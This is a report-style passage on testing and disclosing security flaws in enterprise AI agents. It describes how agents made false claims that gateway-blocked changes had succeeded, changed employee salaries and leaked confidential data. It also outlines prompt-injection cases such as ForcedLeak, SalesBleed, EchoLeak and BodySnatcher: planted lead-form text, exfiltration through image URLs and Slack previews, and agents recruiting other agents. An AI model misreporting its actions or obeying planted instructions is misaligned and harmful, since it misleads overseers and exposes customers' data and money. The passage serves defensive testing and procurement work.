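An attacker can leave an instruction in a record, such as the notes field of a supplier's entry, and wait for a later job to retrieve it. The employee who starts that job may never have dealt with the supplier. If testers reset the database after every session, they delete the instruction before a later job can retrieve it, so their tests can't show whether the attack works.

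Agents can also misuse each other's permissions. Suppose a help-desk agent cannot edit the vendor file but can pass requests to the accounts-payable agent. An outsider who deceives the help-desk agent may still get the file changed if the accounts-payable agent treats every message from inside the company as authorised.

Incomplete logs can hide any of these failures. *WeClawArena* (2026), a test environment for agents that belong to different people, sends every message, tool call and file operation through a single recorder. If a scored action can bypass the recorder, the run cannot reliably show whether an attack succeeded.

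Finally, some changes are much harder to undo than others. Staff can restore an old account number in a minute, but they need a bank's cooperation to recover a payment. One change may also lead to others. John Phillips, an executive at the business software company ServiceNow, told TechTarget that an employee's name change can require updates in several separate systems.

### Customer records and disclosure

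*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), by Salesforce researchers, is one of the first detailed tests of agents in customer-record software. It uses two Salesforce installations filled with invented data, one with 29,101 records for a company that sells to businesses and the other with 54,569 for a company that sells to consumers. Its 3,800 queries cover 19 kinds of work, such as routing a support case or finding an invalid product combination in a quote. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed up to 58% of this work when it received all the information at once, and up to 35% when it had to ask follow-up questions.

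Another 480 queries were for confidential information, including other customers' personal data, internal sales figures and unpublished pricing rules. In the business-to-business installation, the nine models refused between 0% and 2.9% of these requests. The researchers then added an explicit instruction to decline them. With all the information in one message, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals rose from 0.4% to 24%, but its score on two kinds of customer-facing work fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. The instruction generally had less effect in longer conversations.

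These results show that a model does little to protect data when nobody has told it who may see what. A well-configured installation would not give a customer-facing agent access to every other customer's data. The test did not cover wrongful writes, because the agents could only query and search, and it did not include instructions hidden in the records.

Newer models still disclose confidential data. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in October 2026 on 41 tasks across ten simulated business systems, including Salesforce, Slack and the support tool Zendesk. A gateway between the agent and these systems blocked and recorded every attempted change, and the researchers graded each one as if it had succeeded. Of 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation. In 249 runs, the agent sent or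 tried to send sensitive data to the wrong audience, and 18 of the 19 models did this at least once. In one task, twelve models told a customer the company's confidential estimate of how likely that customer was to leave. The tasks differ too much from Salesforce's to show how much models have improved since 2025.

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Nova Pro and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest violation rates, at 22% to 24% of runs, but their results varied widely by type of work. In runs on refunds and orders, Opus 5.5 had violations in 12 of 18 and GPT-6 Astra had none. In runs on confidential fields and planted documents, Opus 5.5 had violations in 3 of 36 and GPT-6 Astra in 12 of 36. The overall ranking would therefore be of little help to a company choosing a model for its finance department.

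Some of the planted text contained no instructions for the agent. In one task, Slack messages falsely said that a solved support ticket had been reopened, although Zendesk still listed it as solved. Sixteen models treated the messages as true, in 47 of 57 runs. A criminal might similarly plant a note saying that accounts staff had confirmed a supplier's new bank details by phone.

The most common violation was a false claim, which appeared in 290 runs. Typically, the gateway refused a change and the agent then told someone the change had gone through. Avoiding violations did not guarantee useful work. Nova Pro completed only 30 of its 122 answered runs correctly.

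### Changes with hidden consequences

In business software, one change often triggers others. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *World of Workflows*, using a developer version of ServiceNow with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automated workflows. In one example, assigning a user more than three pieces of equipment lowers that user's security clearance. The user may then hold equipment that the new clearance does not allow, but the agent sees only a message that the assignment succeeded.

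A tester should check the whole database for changes, not just the field the agent meant to edit. In one experiment, a single operation produced 88 logged changes across four tables. The four models tested completed between 22% and 38% of 50 multi-step tasks, but only 2% to 8% without breaking a stated constraint. When the researchers showed the models a log of every database change, they completed 14% to 30% without breaking one. The experiment involved no attacker, and developers have since replaced all four models.

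A test of finance software should also check that the agent stops for human approval before moving money. *CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) applies this rule to simulated construction companies. The agent must prepare a payment but not execute it, so executing even the correct payment counts as a failure. A program checks each run against a list of changes the agent should have made and another of changes it must not make. Srivastava wrote 1,014 task descriptions and turned 40 into working tests. The best of three openly downloadable models passed 67% of these on a single attempt, but only 38% five times in a row. The lower figure would matter more to a controller who runs the same process every week.

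Neither of these experiments measures resistance to attack. *FinVault* (2026) measures it for financial agents, using databases they can change, limits on their permissions and auditable records of their actions. *FinHarness* (2026) uses the same test set and reports 107 attacks and 107 harmless cases in 31 scenarios, including mortgages, insurance and supply-chain finance. Some of the attacks use fabricated documents, and a false invoice would be an attack of the same kind.

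### ServiceNow's salary test

In 2025 ServiceNow's own security testers persuaded an AI agent built for routine personnel requests to change employees' salaries. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) recounts an interview with Analytics India Magazine in which Pat Casey, the company's chief technology officer, disclosed this. The agent was not supposed to use the function that edits pay records, but nothing prevented it.

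Cross calls this a permissions gap, not a model failure. It seems to be both, since the model also followed a request it should have refused, but the permission is the part a deployer can fix.

Cross's article describes a general approach but, despite its headline, does not identify a specific fix to the agent. It recommends listing every agent and what it can change, giving an agent that answers questions about leave read-only access to leave balances, and requiring human approval for high-risk actions. It also recommends testing and approving changes to an agent's instructions as a company would for other software. For monitoring, ServiceNow points to its own product, AI Control Tower. The article does not give the number of attempts, the model or the exact attack, so the case proves that such a change was possible, but readers cannot tell how easy it was.

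Casey also thinks full automation is the wrong goal for high-stakes work. Fortune (2026) reported in May that ServiceNow was expanding a range of agents that complete whole processes without human intervention, including in personnel and finance. A customer therefore needs to find out which steps the product leaves to a person.

### A test plan for the accounts-payable agent

To test an accounts-payable agent that can change suppliers' bank details, a company would build a copy of its finance system with invented suppliers but its real permissions and workflow rules. It would replace the bank connection and outgoing email with recorders, so no money or message could leave. Without this isolation, a test could affect real systems. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites an Anthropic incident report in which models under evaluation took unauthorised actions on the live internet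 because a third party's test environment was misconfigured or deliberately connected to it.

The table sets out eight cases. Testers would repeat each attack many times and adapt it to this agent.

| Case | Attacker's position | Forbidden end state | Pass condition | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planted bank change | Outsider who emails an invoice | A new account number in the vendor file | The agent enters the genuine invoice and changes nothing else | The email, all tool calls, and the database before and after |
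| 2. Genuine bank change | None; staff have confirmed the change by phone | The old number remains, or another supplier's record changes | Only the correct field changes | The confirmation and the full list of database changes |
| 3. Stored text | Supplier who can write in its own notes field | A later job changes bank details because of the note | Jobs over the next two weeks leave the details alone | The note's history and a log of each job that reads it |
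| 4. Disclosure | Supplier asking about its own invoice | Another supplier's data in a reply or attachment | The reply answers the question using only the sender's data | Complete outgoing messages and a log of records read |
| 5. Combined steps | Outsider posing as a new supplier | The agent creates the supplier, enters its invoice and releases payment | The payment waits for a person who did none of the earlier steps | The identity behind each step |
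| 6. Second agent | Outsider who can message the help-desk agent | A vendor-file change that the outsider had no authority to request | The accounts-payable agent refuses or asks an authorised employee | Both agents' logs, linked to the original request |
| 7. Failed update | None; testers make the finance system reject an edit | The agent reports the edit as done, or the attempt is missing from its log | The agent reports the failure and its log matches the finance system's | Both logs and the agent's report |
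| 8. Recovery | Testers who have already made a false change | A payment to the false account, or a copy of the number left in another system | Staff find and correct every copy before the next payment run | Times of detection and repair, and a list of affected systems |

In case 3, testers should keep the database between jobs and try two kinds of note. One would order the agent to change the account number. The other would falsely state that accounts staff had already approved the change, since that kind of statement misled most of the models in Sadon and colleagues' study.

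Case 2 is included because an agent that refuses every bank change would otherwise look secure. Case 8 tests the company as much as the agent. If payments go out every night and staff need three days to notice a false account number, even a rare successful attack will cost money.

### How permissions and approvals change the results

Suppose the model is so gullible that it obeys every planted instruction. The same model would still produce different results under different settings.

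| Case | Changes take effect at once | A person approves each change | No permission to edit the vendor file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bank change | Fails | Depends on the reviewer | Passes, because the finance system refuses the edit |
| Stored text | Fails | Depends on the reviewer, whom the note may also mislead | Passes, but the agent may still give staff the false number |
| Disclosure by email | Fails | Fails, unless a person also approves replies | Fails |

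Removing write access gives the clearest improvement, because the result no longer depends on the model. But an employee must then make genuine changes to bank details. If that employee relies on the agent's summary of the email, the attack can still work.

A test of the approval setting has to include the people who approve. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions about agents' requests, half of which were unsafe. Volunteers who saw a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the user's original restriction and a chronological log approved 32.5%. Those who saw the same facts with the pending action connected to the relevant earlier steps approved 24%. The drop from 32.5% to 24% could be due to chance, because each group had only 20 people. Finance staff who see hundreds of genuine requests for every false one may approve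 more out of habit.

If the agent proposed a fraudulent change in 10 of 100 attacks and reviewers approved a quarter of those, two or three attacks would succeed. A tester who stopped at the approval screen could report 10 successes or none. A better test would mix the false requests into a reviewer's ordinary work on the test system and count the changes that reach the vendor file.

Software can make some of these decisions instead. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracks where the agent's data came from and blocks actions that break the user's restriction or that it cannot assess. With one small model, harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. But when the monitor received incomplete records of the agent's activity, the share of legitimate tasks completed dropped to about 77%. Poor logs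 can therefore make a control disrupt legitimate work, as well as make an attack hard to investigate.

Rules written for one installation can change the outcome even more. *LivePI* (2026) added seven such rules, covering sensitive resources such as wallet credentials, which reduced the attack success rate to 0% in a rerun of its attacks. It measured the rules' effect on ordinary work with tasks that mostly used other tools, so the results are weak evidence of how much legitimate work strict rules would block. If a vendor advertised the 0%, that figure would reflect the seven rules as much as the agent, and a customer without them should not expect the same protection.

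### Who can run these tests

The vendor can read the product's code and full logs and fix what it finds, so it is well placed to run cases 1, 4 and 6 on the standard configuration before each release. But it cannot know how each customer divides duties or which old workflow copies bank details into another system. Sales demonstrations are even less informative because, as Srivastava points out, any agent will look brilliant on a few invoices the vendor has picked.

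The deployer knows its own permissions and procedures, so it has to take part in cases 5, 7 and 8. But few finance departments employ anyone who can write a good attack. They could hire outside testers, or the vendor could supply a test installation and a set of cases that customers adapt. Business software companies already offer some of the infrastructure, such as ServiceNow's free developer version, although a new copy will not contain a customer's own rules.

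Automated testing services take less effort, but they miss a lot. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on ten working agent applications, including a banking assistant and an online shop. Each service had to cause specific policy violations in 46 scenarios, and the researchers checked the outcomes independently of the services' reports. Success rates ranged from 21.0% to 25.4%. Together the services succeeded in 18 scenarios. In the other 28, the agent may have been secure or the services may have been too weak to break it.

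A deployer can partly check whether a testing service is able to find weaknesses by first running it against a deliberately weakened copy of the agent, such as one instructed to trust every supplier email. If the service cannot hijack that copy, its clean result on the real agent is very little evidence that the agent is secure.

If the testers record the versions and permissions they tested, the company can tell which cases to repeat when something changes. A new model would require repeating all eight cases, while a new payment schedule might require only the recovery test. A small company with a few days for testing could first remove the agent's access to bank details, then use the time to test for disclosure and false reports, which that restriction does not prevent.

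## What do vendors of enterprise agents publish about security?

A company that cannot run its own attacks on an agent has to rely on what the vendor discloses. Enterprise vendors typically publish a lot about their certifications and very little about how their agents performed under attack. The broadest evidence is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the public documents for 30 widely used agents.

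### The 2025 AI Agent Index

The researchers selected 30 products from 95 candidates. Each could choose and use tools with little supervision, needed no programming to set up, and had either a prominent developer or a large public following. Thirteen are enterprise platforms on which companies build agents for their own workflows, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Salesforce's Agentforce and ServiceNow's AI Agents. The others are 12 chat products and 5 agents that mainly operate a browser or a device.

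The AI Agent Index has 45 fields for each agent, filled in from information that was public on 31 December 2025. A second researcher reviewed every entry, and developers had four weeks to correct mistakes. The index's *Further Details* reports that 23% of the companies responded, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Staufer and colleagues found that 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about third-party testing. Only five had no documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001, so at least 20 had a documented standard but no published internal safety results.

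Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. They cover guardrails, isolation from other systems, the risks evaluated, internal test results, third-party tests, benchmarks, bug bounties and known incidents. For enterprise agents, the researchers found no information in 69 of 104 safety fields (66%), compared with 42 of 96 (44%) for chat agents. The gap probably exists partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell chat agents and already publish safety reports on their models, while enterprise vendors, according to Staufer and colleagues, treat safety mainly as a matter of compliance and data security.

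The researchers found no documented way to stop a running agent in HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx or n8n. An administrator who sees an accounts-payable agent changing the wrong records needs to know how to stop it at once, preferably without switching off every other agent.

However, the number of completed fields does not measure security. An empty incident field may mean that nobody has reported an incident. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, and its incident entry describes an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. Staufer and colleagues name eight agents with incidents or reported security concerns, including the enterprise products of Google, Microsoft and ServiceNow. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a press release about the Index, gives the number as five.

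The researchers did not test the agents themselves, and they could not see confidential documents. A vendor that shows customers detailed test results under a confidentiality agreement could therefore look the same in the Index as one that has never tested its agent. The Index also excludes agents built for a single kind of work, so Microsoft's Payables Agent would not have qualified.

### HubSpot Breeze

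HubSpot sells software for managing customer records, and Breeze is its range of AI agents. Customers can build their own agents by filling in templates. An agent's actions require human approval by default, but customers can set up agents that run without approval whenever something changes in the database.

Staufer and colleagues use Breeze as their case study of an enterprise platform. They found compliance documents, a filter called PurpleLlama that protects the model, and a penetration test by Packetlabs, but no published method or results for the test.

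HubSpot does offer buyers more than this. Its *Trust Center* describes a 2025 penetration test of its web application, "including the LLMs that power HubSpot's AI features". According to the site, the testers' attestation sets out the scope, methods, key findings and fixes. Customers can open the site's restricted documents after confirming their email address, and anyone else must first accept a confidentiality agreement online. The attestation is presumably one of these documents, since the researchers found no public results. If so, the Index is accurate about what is public, but buyers can get more than it reports.

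HubSpot's announcement doesn't specify what testing "the LLMs" involved. The testers may have planted instructions in emails and customer records for an agent to find, or they may only have typed hostile requests into a chat window. A buyer who opens the attestation should check which they did. In its marketing case study, Packetlabs describes the main aims as protecting customer data and checking staff access, and mentions finding "hard-to-detect vulnerabilities" without describing them.

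Outsiders can't check claims about confidential test results. In *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, the security company Adversa AI asserts that Packetlabs found a low overall risk but that HubSpot had not completely fixed prompt injection. Adversa AI cites the Index and HubSpot's pages rather than the test report, and Staufer and colleagues found no published results. A buyer would have to ask HubSpot whether the claims are true.

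The scope of HubSpot's SOC 2 reports has changed from year to year. The 2024 report covered most of the company's AI features but excluded ChatSpot. The 2025 report covered everything on general release by 30 April 2025, including Breeze, so an agent launched that May could not be covered until the next report. HubSpot describes the 2026 report as covering security, availability and confidentiality, and does not list processing integrity, which is an optional category.

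HubSpot also publishes what it calls AI model cards. The card for *Breeze Agents* describes 14 agents, including one that answers customer support requests and another that researches sales prospects. For every agent, it cites the same three documents: a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and a checklist and a list of ten major risks from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The OWASP list includes prompt injection, so HubSpot has evidently considered it. But buyers can't tell from a reference to a list of risks how often attacks on the support agent succeed.

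### Salesforce Agentforce

Salesforce, the largest seller of customer-record software, lists many more documents. Its *Agentforce & Einstein Platform* page has 125, although the page also covers many older AI features. The entries from November 2026 include SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports on Agentforce, a penetration test summary, and the ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 statements of applicability, which list the controls Salesforce has adopted.

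Salesforce restricts access to some of its reports. Its *SOC 2 Report* (2025), one of those that cover Agentforce services, requires a login. Its *C5 (ISAE 3000) Report*, which uses the German government's criteria for cloud security, opens with a confidentiality statement that the reader must accept. The shorter *SOC 3 Report* (2026) covers May to September 2026 and the same three categories as HubSpot's SOC 2 report, so it also leaves out processing integrity.

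Someone worried about hijacking would be most interested in the penetration test. But Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2025) covers only the tests performed and their scope, and "does not contain details of vulnerabilities or findings". Salesforce applies the same rule to a sales agent sold under the Qualified brand (*Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary*, 2026) and, according to its *External Security Assessments* page, to outside tests in general.

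The summary refers readers to the SOC 2 report for an outside opinion on how Salesforce handles the flaws that testers find. A buyer who reads both will learn that someone tested Agentforce, what the test covered, and whether Salesforce's process for fixing flaws works. Neither document is designed to report whether the testers managed to hijack the agent.

Salesforce described its testing more fully in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published under a voluntary reporting scheme hosted by the OECD. Its security team tests Agentforce for manipulated goals and instructions, false information planted in the material an agent consults, corrupted memory, and attacks that involve several agents. Salesforce appears to be testing for the right problems, because these correspond well to the failures that matter for business records.

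In that report, Salesforce counts 19 internal and 2 external red-team exercises up to September 2024, before Agentforce went on general sale. It also reports cutting toxic, biased or unsafe output by 35% in a marketing feature, and reducing biased output in a partner's project from 69% to 4%. It gives no comparable figure for attacks on Agentforce, although Salesforce's own researchers have published detailed and unflattering results for models working in the company's software. *CRMArena-Pro* measured how often nine models refused to reveal confidential customer data.

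The table compares what the two companies offer.

| | HubSpot Breeze | Salesforce Agentforce |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Available to customers, and to others who accept a confidentiality agreement | Login required for at least one report that covers Agentforce services |
| Penetration test | Attestation that, according to HubSpot, includes methods, key findings and fixes | Summary of the tests and scope, without findings |
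| Public description of AI security work | Model cards that refer to three risk documents | 2025 report that names the kinds of attack tested |
| Public attack success rate for the agent | None in these documents | None in these documents |

Product manuals can fill some of the gaps. Microsoft's public documentation for the Payables Agent explains its default permissions and which steps wait for a person, so before signing a contract, a buyer can work out what a hijacked agent could reach. ServiceNow's most revealing disclosure about an attack on an agent, its salary test, came from an interview. A buyer who had read only ServiceNow's certificates would not have known to ask whether an agent could edit pay records.

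### System cards

Model developers publish more about attacks, mainly in system cards. Staufer and colleagues found four agents with their own system cards: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. None of these is a platform for business workflows.

Even the count of four may be too high. In their case study, the researchers describe ChatGPT Agent as one of only two systems with a dedicated card, the other being Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Their entry for Claude Code relies on the card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that people can also use without Claude Code. That card has a section on the misuse of agents and results from a Gray Swan benchmark on attacks against models that use tools. This evidence is relevant, but it does not come from testing Claude Code as customers install it.

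OpenAI's card comes closest to describing a finished product. The company tested ChatGPT Agent for breaches of its usage policies, jailbreaks, false statements, unfairness, help with weapons, hacking ability and autonomy. The agent asks for approval before sensitive steps, such as making a purchase, and runs on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. Because OpenAI controls the model, the software around it and the computer, its testers can examine almost the same system that customers use.

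Anthropic splits its security information on Claude Code between the Opus 4.5 card, which covers the model's behaviour, and its product documentation, which covers the protections around the model. By default, the agent can only read files and must ask before changing them or running commands. Customers can also block those commands from accessing the network and most of the computer's files. These restrictions reduce the harm from a model that occasionally obeys a planted instruction, but how much depends on whether the customer keeps them on.

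Google's card describes a model that developers use to build agents that operate a browser. A company that builds an invoice agent on this model still has to supply the instructions and permissions and decide which steps need approval, so the card does not describe the finished agent.

The cards also reflect the developers' priorities. According to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google concentrate on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse. Those subjects matter to the public, but a finance director will find the part on prompt injection more useful.

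### From the model to the product

Many enterprise vendors build on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and may refer buyers who ask about prompt injection to the model developer's system card. Leon Staufer, quoted by the University of Cambridge, says many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model and disclose little about the agent built on it.

Suppose the vendor of an accounts-payable agent cites a system card in which 1% of attacks succeeded. The model's developer measured that rate with its own instructions, tools and test tasks. The vendor wrote new instructions, connected the model to a mailbox, and gave it a tool that edits bank details. An attack that failed against the developer's test agent might succeed against the vendor's agent because a request to update a supplier's account looks like normal work for an invoice agent.

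The figure may also depend on protections that the product lacks, such as the safeguards Anthropic adds to its browser extension. A vendor that uses the model without those safeguards cannot claim the lower attack success rate. But the product may be safer than the card suggests if its permissions prevent the action the attacker wants.

The buyer first has to know which model the product uses. Staufer and colleagues found that nine of the 13 enterprise platforms let customers choose between models from different providers. HubSpot chose the model automatically and, at the end of 2025, supported only OpenAI's. Adversa AI has since listed both GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for HubSpot's Breeze. If both descriptions were right when written, a customer who had read only OpenAI's system cards would have needed to read one of Anthropic's as well, but might not have known that the models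 had changed.

A model's card is still worth reading. If the vendor confirms the exact version, the card gives the buyer some idea of how readily the model follows planted instructions and helps the buyer compare products that use different models. Because many vendors share a few models, one thorough test of a model can be useful to buyers of dozens of products, but it can't replace a test of the product itself. Staufer and colleagues warn of "false assurance from model-only documentation", because no single company in the chain is clearly responsible for the whole agent.

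### Why vendors keep results confidential

Vendors usually justify confidentiality by saying the details are sensitive. *AutoRFP.ai PenTest*, a page from a company that sells software for answering requests for proposals, gives this reason for withholding its test reports and offers customers a letter confirming the tests instead. The concern is reasonable because a penetration test report can contain instructions for breaking in, and if thousands of customers share a platform, the same attack might work on many of them.

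The argument for keeping attacks private is stronger for prompt injection than for ordinary software flaws. Once a vendor has fixed a faulty login page and its customers have the new version, publishing the old attack does little harm. But a vendor that blocks one wording of a planted instruction cannot be sure that a slightly different one will fail, so it has good reason to withhold the text of successful attacks even long after the test.

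But this does not explain why a vendor would hide whether the testers tried prompt injection, or how often it worked. Anthropic publishes attack success rates without publishing the attacks. HubSpot posts dated accounts of ordinary flaws after fixing them, so it does not keep every weakness secret permanently.

Published numbers can also mislead. Salesforce points out that a model may score unusually well on a public test because the test was in its training data, and that a single score shows little about how severe the failures were. A vendor may also worry that if it publishes a 2% attack success rate, buyers will choose a competitor that has published nothing. If most vendors think this way, none will want to publish first, including those with good results.

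Confidentiality agreements solve part of the problem by letting a vendor show its results to customers without publishing them. However, they often limit who within a customer's company can read the documents. Slack, which Salesforce owns, says in its *Privacy and security request form* that it shares its SOC 2 report only with a customer's policy, legal or security staff, or with its workspace administrators. Under similar terms, the finance manager who knows which payments would be easiest to misdirect may never see the report on an invoice agent.

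Such agreements can also keep customers from comparing documents with one another. Delve's customers, for example, could compare their SOC 2 reports only after links to the confidential files leaked.

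## What happens when outsiders find a flaw in an enterprise agent?

Much of what the public knows about attacks on enterprise agents comes from outside researchers. When they find a flaw, they usually report it to the vendor privately and publish it after a fix or an agreed delay, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. Researchers have disclosed flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce this way at least three times since 2025, and one of the later flaws bypassed the protection Salesforce had introduced to fix the first.

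### ForcedLeak and SalesBleed

Companies that use Salesforce can put a Web-to-Lead form on their public website, where anyone interested in their products can leave contact details. Each submission becomes a record, called a lead, in the company's customer database. An outsider can therefore write text into the database without logging in, and an agent may read that text weeks later, when an employee asks about the lead.

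In July 2025 the security company Noma found that such a form was enough for an indirect prompt injection attack, which it named ForcedLeak. The planted instruction made the agent look up other leads' email addresses and put them into the web address of an image. When the image loaded on the employee's screen, the data went to a server outside the company. Salesforce allowed images only from approved sites, but Willison explains in *ForcedLeak* that the registration of one approved domain had expired, so the researchers could buy it.

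Noma reported the ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce on 28 July. Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later. It does not tell researchers when to expect a fix, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and, on 8 September, began checking its agents' output against a list of approved destinations called Trusted URLs. Noma published its findings on 25 September. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the flaw affected every customer that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on.

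Salesforce released patches that stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, according to its statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. The fix was narrow because an agent could still mistake a lead's text for an instruction and search other customers' records, though it could no longer send the results to an unapproved site. The magazine advised customers to search the leads they had already collected, which might also contain planted text.

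A year later, another security company, Zenity, published SalesBleed, which started from the same form. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, a Russian news report, describes three flaws:

- The Trusted URLs check misread certain kinds of web address, so data could again leave inside the address of an image. The agent might tell the employee that security policy had blocked the content when the data had already gone.
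- Slack automatically contacts any linked site to prepare a preview, so a link in a message could leak data before anyone clicked it.
- The agent could reply in Slack conversations without asking the employee and without clearly showing who had started the message. An outsider could use it to send phishing messages to staff.

The planted lead also stayed in the database, so each new question about it gave the instruction another chance to work.

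Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, writes that Salesforce fixed the Trusted URLs bypass on 18 August and that this resolved the issues. But the Slack problems took longer to fix. According to 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, Zenity confirmed on 20 August that messages now identified the sender, and on 21 September that the agent now asked before posting, which was the last fix. Zenity published three days later.

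| | ForcedLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|
| Time from report to fix | 42 days | 78 days for the Trusted URLs bypass; up to 112 days for the rest |
| What the fix blocked | Sending data to unapproved addresses | The known ways around the approved list, and Slack replies that no employee has confirmed |
| What it left in place | An agent that may obey a stranger's text and can read other customers' records | The same, and an employee may still approve a misleading message |

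Both fixes act when data leaves or a message goes out. A check on web addresses does not depend on the model's judgement, but it protects customers only if the vendor has found every route by which data can leave. Zenity traces the image method back to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger used it against Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

Blocking outbound data, as Trusted URLs does, would also do little to protect the accounts-payable agent. An attacker who wants to put a new bank account number in the vendor file does not need the agent to send anything outside the company.

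### Three rounds with Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their email, chats and files. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the research group Aim Labs described how an email could make Copilot leak some of this material. The employee did not have to open the email, because Copilot might retrieve it while answering an unrelated question. Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025, and the fix had reached customers by June, according to Willison (*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*).

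Another security company, Varonis, published SearchLeak in June 2026, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose emails, calendar entries and files after a user clicked one link to a genuine microsoft.com address. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) explains that Varonis combined a prompt injection with two conventional web flaws. A tester who examined only the model, or only the website, could have missed the combination.

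*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes three more attacks on Copilot that required no click. It comes from Cato Networks, which now includes the team that found EchoLeak. Data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's documentation described a block on outbound traffic from the area where this code runs, but the block failed. Microsoft closed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November.

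The finders concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). Cato has an interest in that conclusion because it sells protection against such attacks, and three successful attacks are not enough to tell how many others Microsoft's defences now stop. But the recurrence shows that a buyer learns little from hearing that a vendor has fixed a particular attack. A useful retest would look for new routes to the same result, as an adaptive attacker would.

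### ServiceNow's agents

In October 2025 Aaron Costello of AppOmni, another security company, found that someone who knew only an employee's email address could act as that employee in ServiceNow. ServiceNow had shipped all its customers the same secret credential for connecting outside chat services, and the software identified people by email address alone. An attacker could impersonate an administrator and have an AI agent create a new account with full powers. AppOmni called the flaw BodySnatcher.

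AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October. A week later ServiceNow had updated most of the installations it hosts, and it sent patches to customers that run the software themselves. AppOmni published the details in January 2026.

In BodySnatcher, the agent carried out a request from someone who appeared to be an administrator, without any planted instruction. The underlying mistake was an old kind that a conventional penetration test of the chat connection might have caught. The agent made it more dangerous by giving the impostor a quick way to change records. Testing an agent only for prompt injection would therefore be incomplete, as would testing only its login page.

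### When the vendor says it is not a flaw

ServiceNow responded differently to another of Costello's findings. In November 2025, AppOmni described how text planted in a record could lead a weaker agent to recruit a more powerful one. The second agent could then copy or change data using the permissions of the employee who started the job. ServiceNow's default settings made this possible by grouping agents and letting them discover one another.

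ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended, and clarified its documentation instead of changing the product. Costello also attributed the behaviour to the default settings, not a bug in the AI. ServiceNow's position has some merit. Agents need to find each other to pass work along, which is part of what customers pay for, and an administrator can separate the agents or require a person to supervise them. But the administrator has to know about the danger first, and a note in the documentation will reach fewer customers than a safer default.

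Salesforce made a related argument about PipeLeak, the flaw that came between ForcedLeak and SalesBleed. According to a CSO Online article reposted by longform.social, it called the leak "configuration-specific", meaning that the outcome depended on how the customer had set up the agent. Capsule Security published PipeLeak in April 2026, and it too used a public lead form. A VentureBeat article reposted by diyhaven858.wasmer.app reports that Capsule found no limit on how much customer data the agent would send out, and that the employee saw no sign of the leak.

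But Claw Times reports that Salesforce later "remediated the specific scenario described" and made human confirmation the default when agents act by email. The change suggests the old default was part of the problem, even if a careful customer could have avoided it.

Capsule found a similar flaw in Microsoft's agent-building product, Copilot Studio, where the planted text arrived through a SharePoint form. Microsoft treated it as a vulnerability and rated its severity 7.5 out of 10. The two vendors labeled nearly the same problem differently, so counting the flaws each vendor acknowledges is a poor way to compare their products.

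### Whether customers hear about a flaw

When customers install software themselves, the vendor has to tell them about a security fix so they can apply it. The notice usually includes a CVE, a public identifier for a known vulnerability, which administrators use to check whether they are still running the faulty version.

With hosted software, the vendor corrects its own copy and every customer gets the fix at once. Microsoft patched SearchLeak this way, and customers did not have to do anything, according to ThreatCluster. Fixing flaws centrally is faster and more reliable than waiting for thousands of companies to install an update, but it also lets a vendor fix a flaw without telling anyone. A customer that never hears of the flaw has no reason to check whether someone used it to steal data before the fix.

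Capsule found the Copilot Studio flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. VentureBeat advised companies that ran agents triggered by SharePoint forms to search their logs from that period for signs of an attack. Companies could make this check only because Microsoft and Capsule had made the flaw public. The official CVE record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), appeared a week after the patch, but its title does not mention prompt injection, and Capsule did not publish its fuller account until April.

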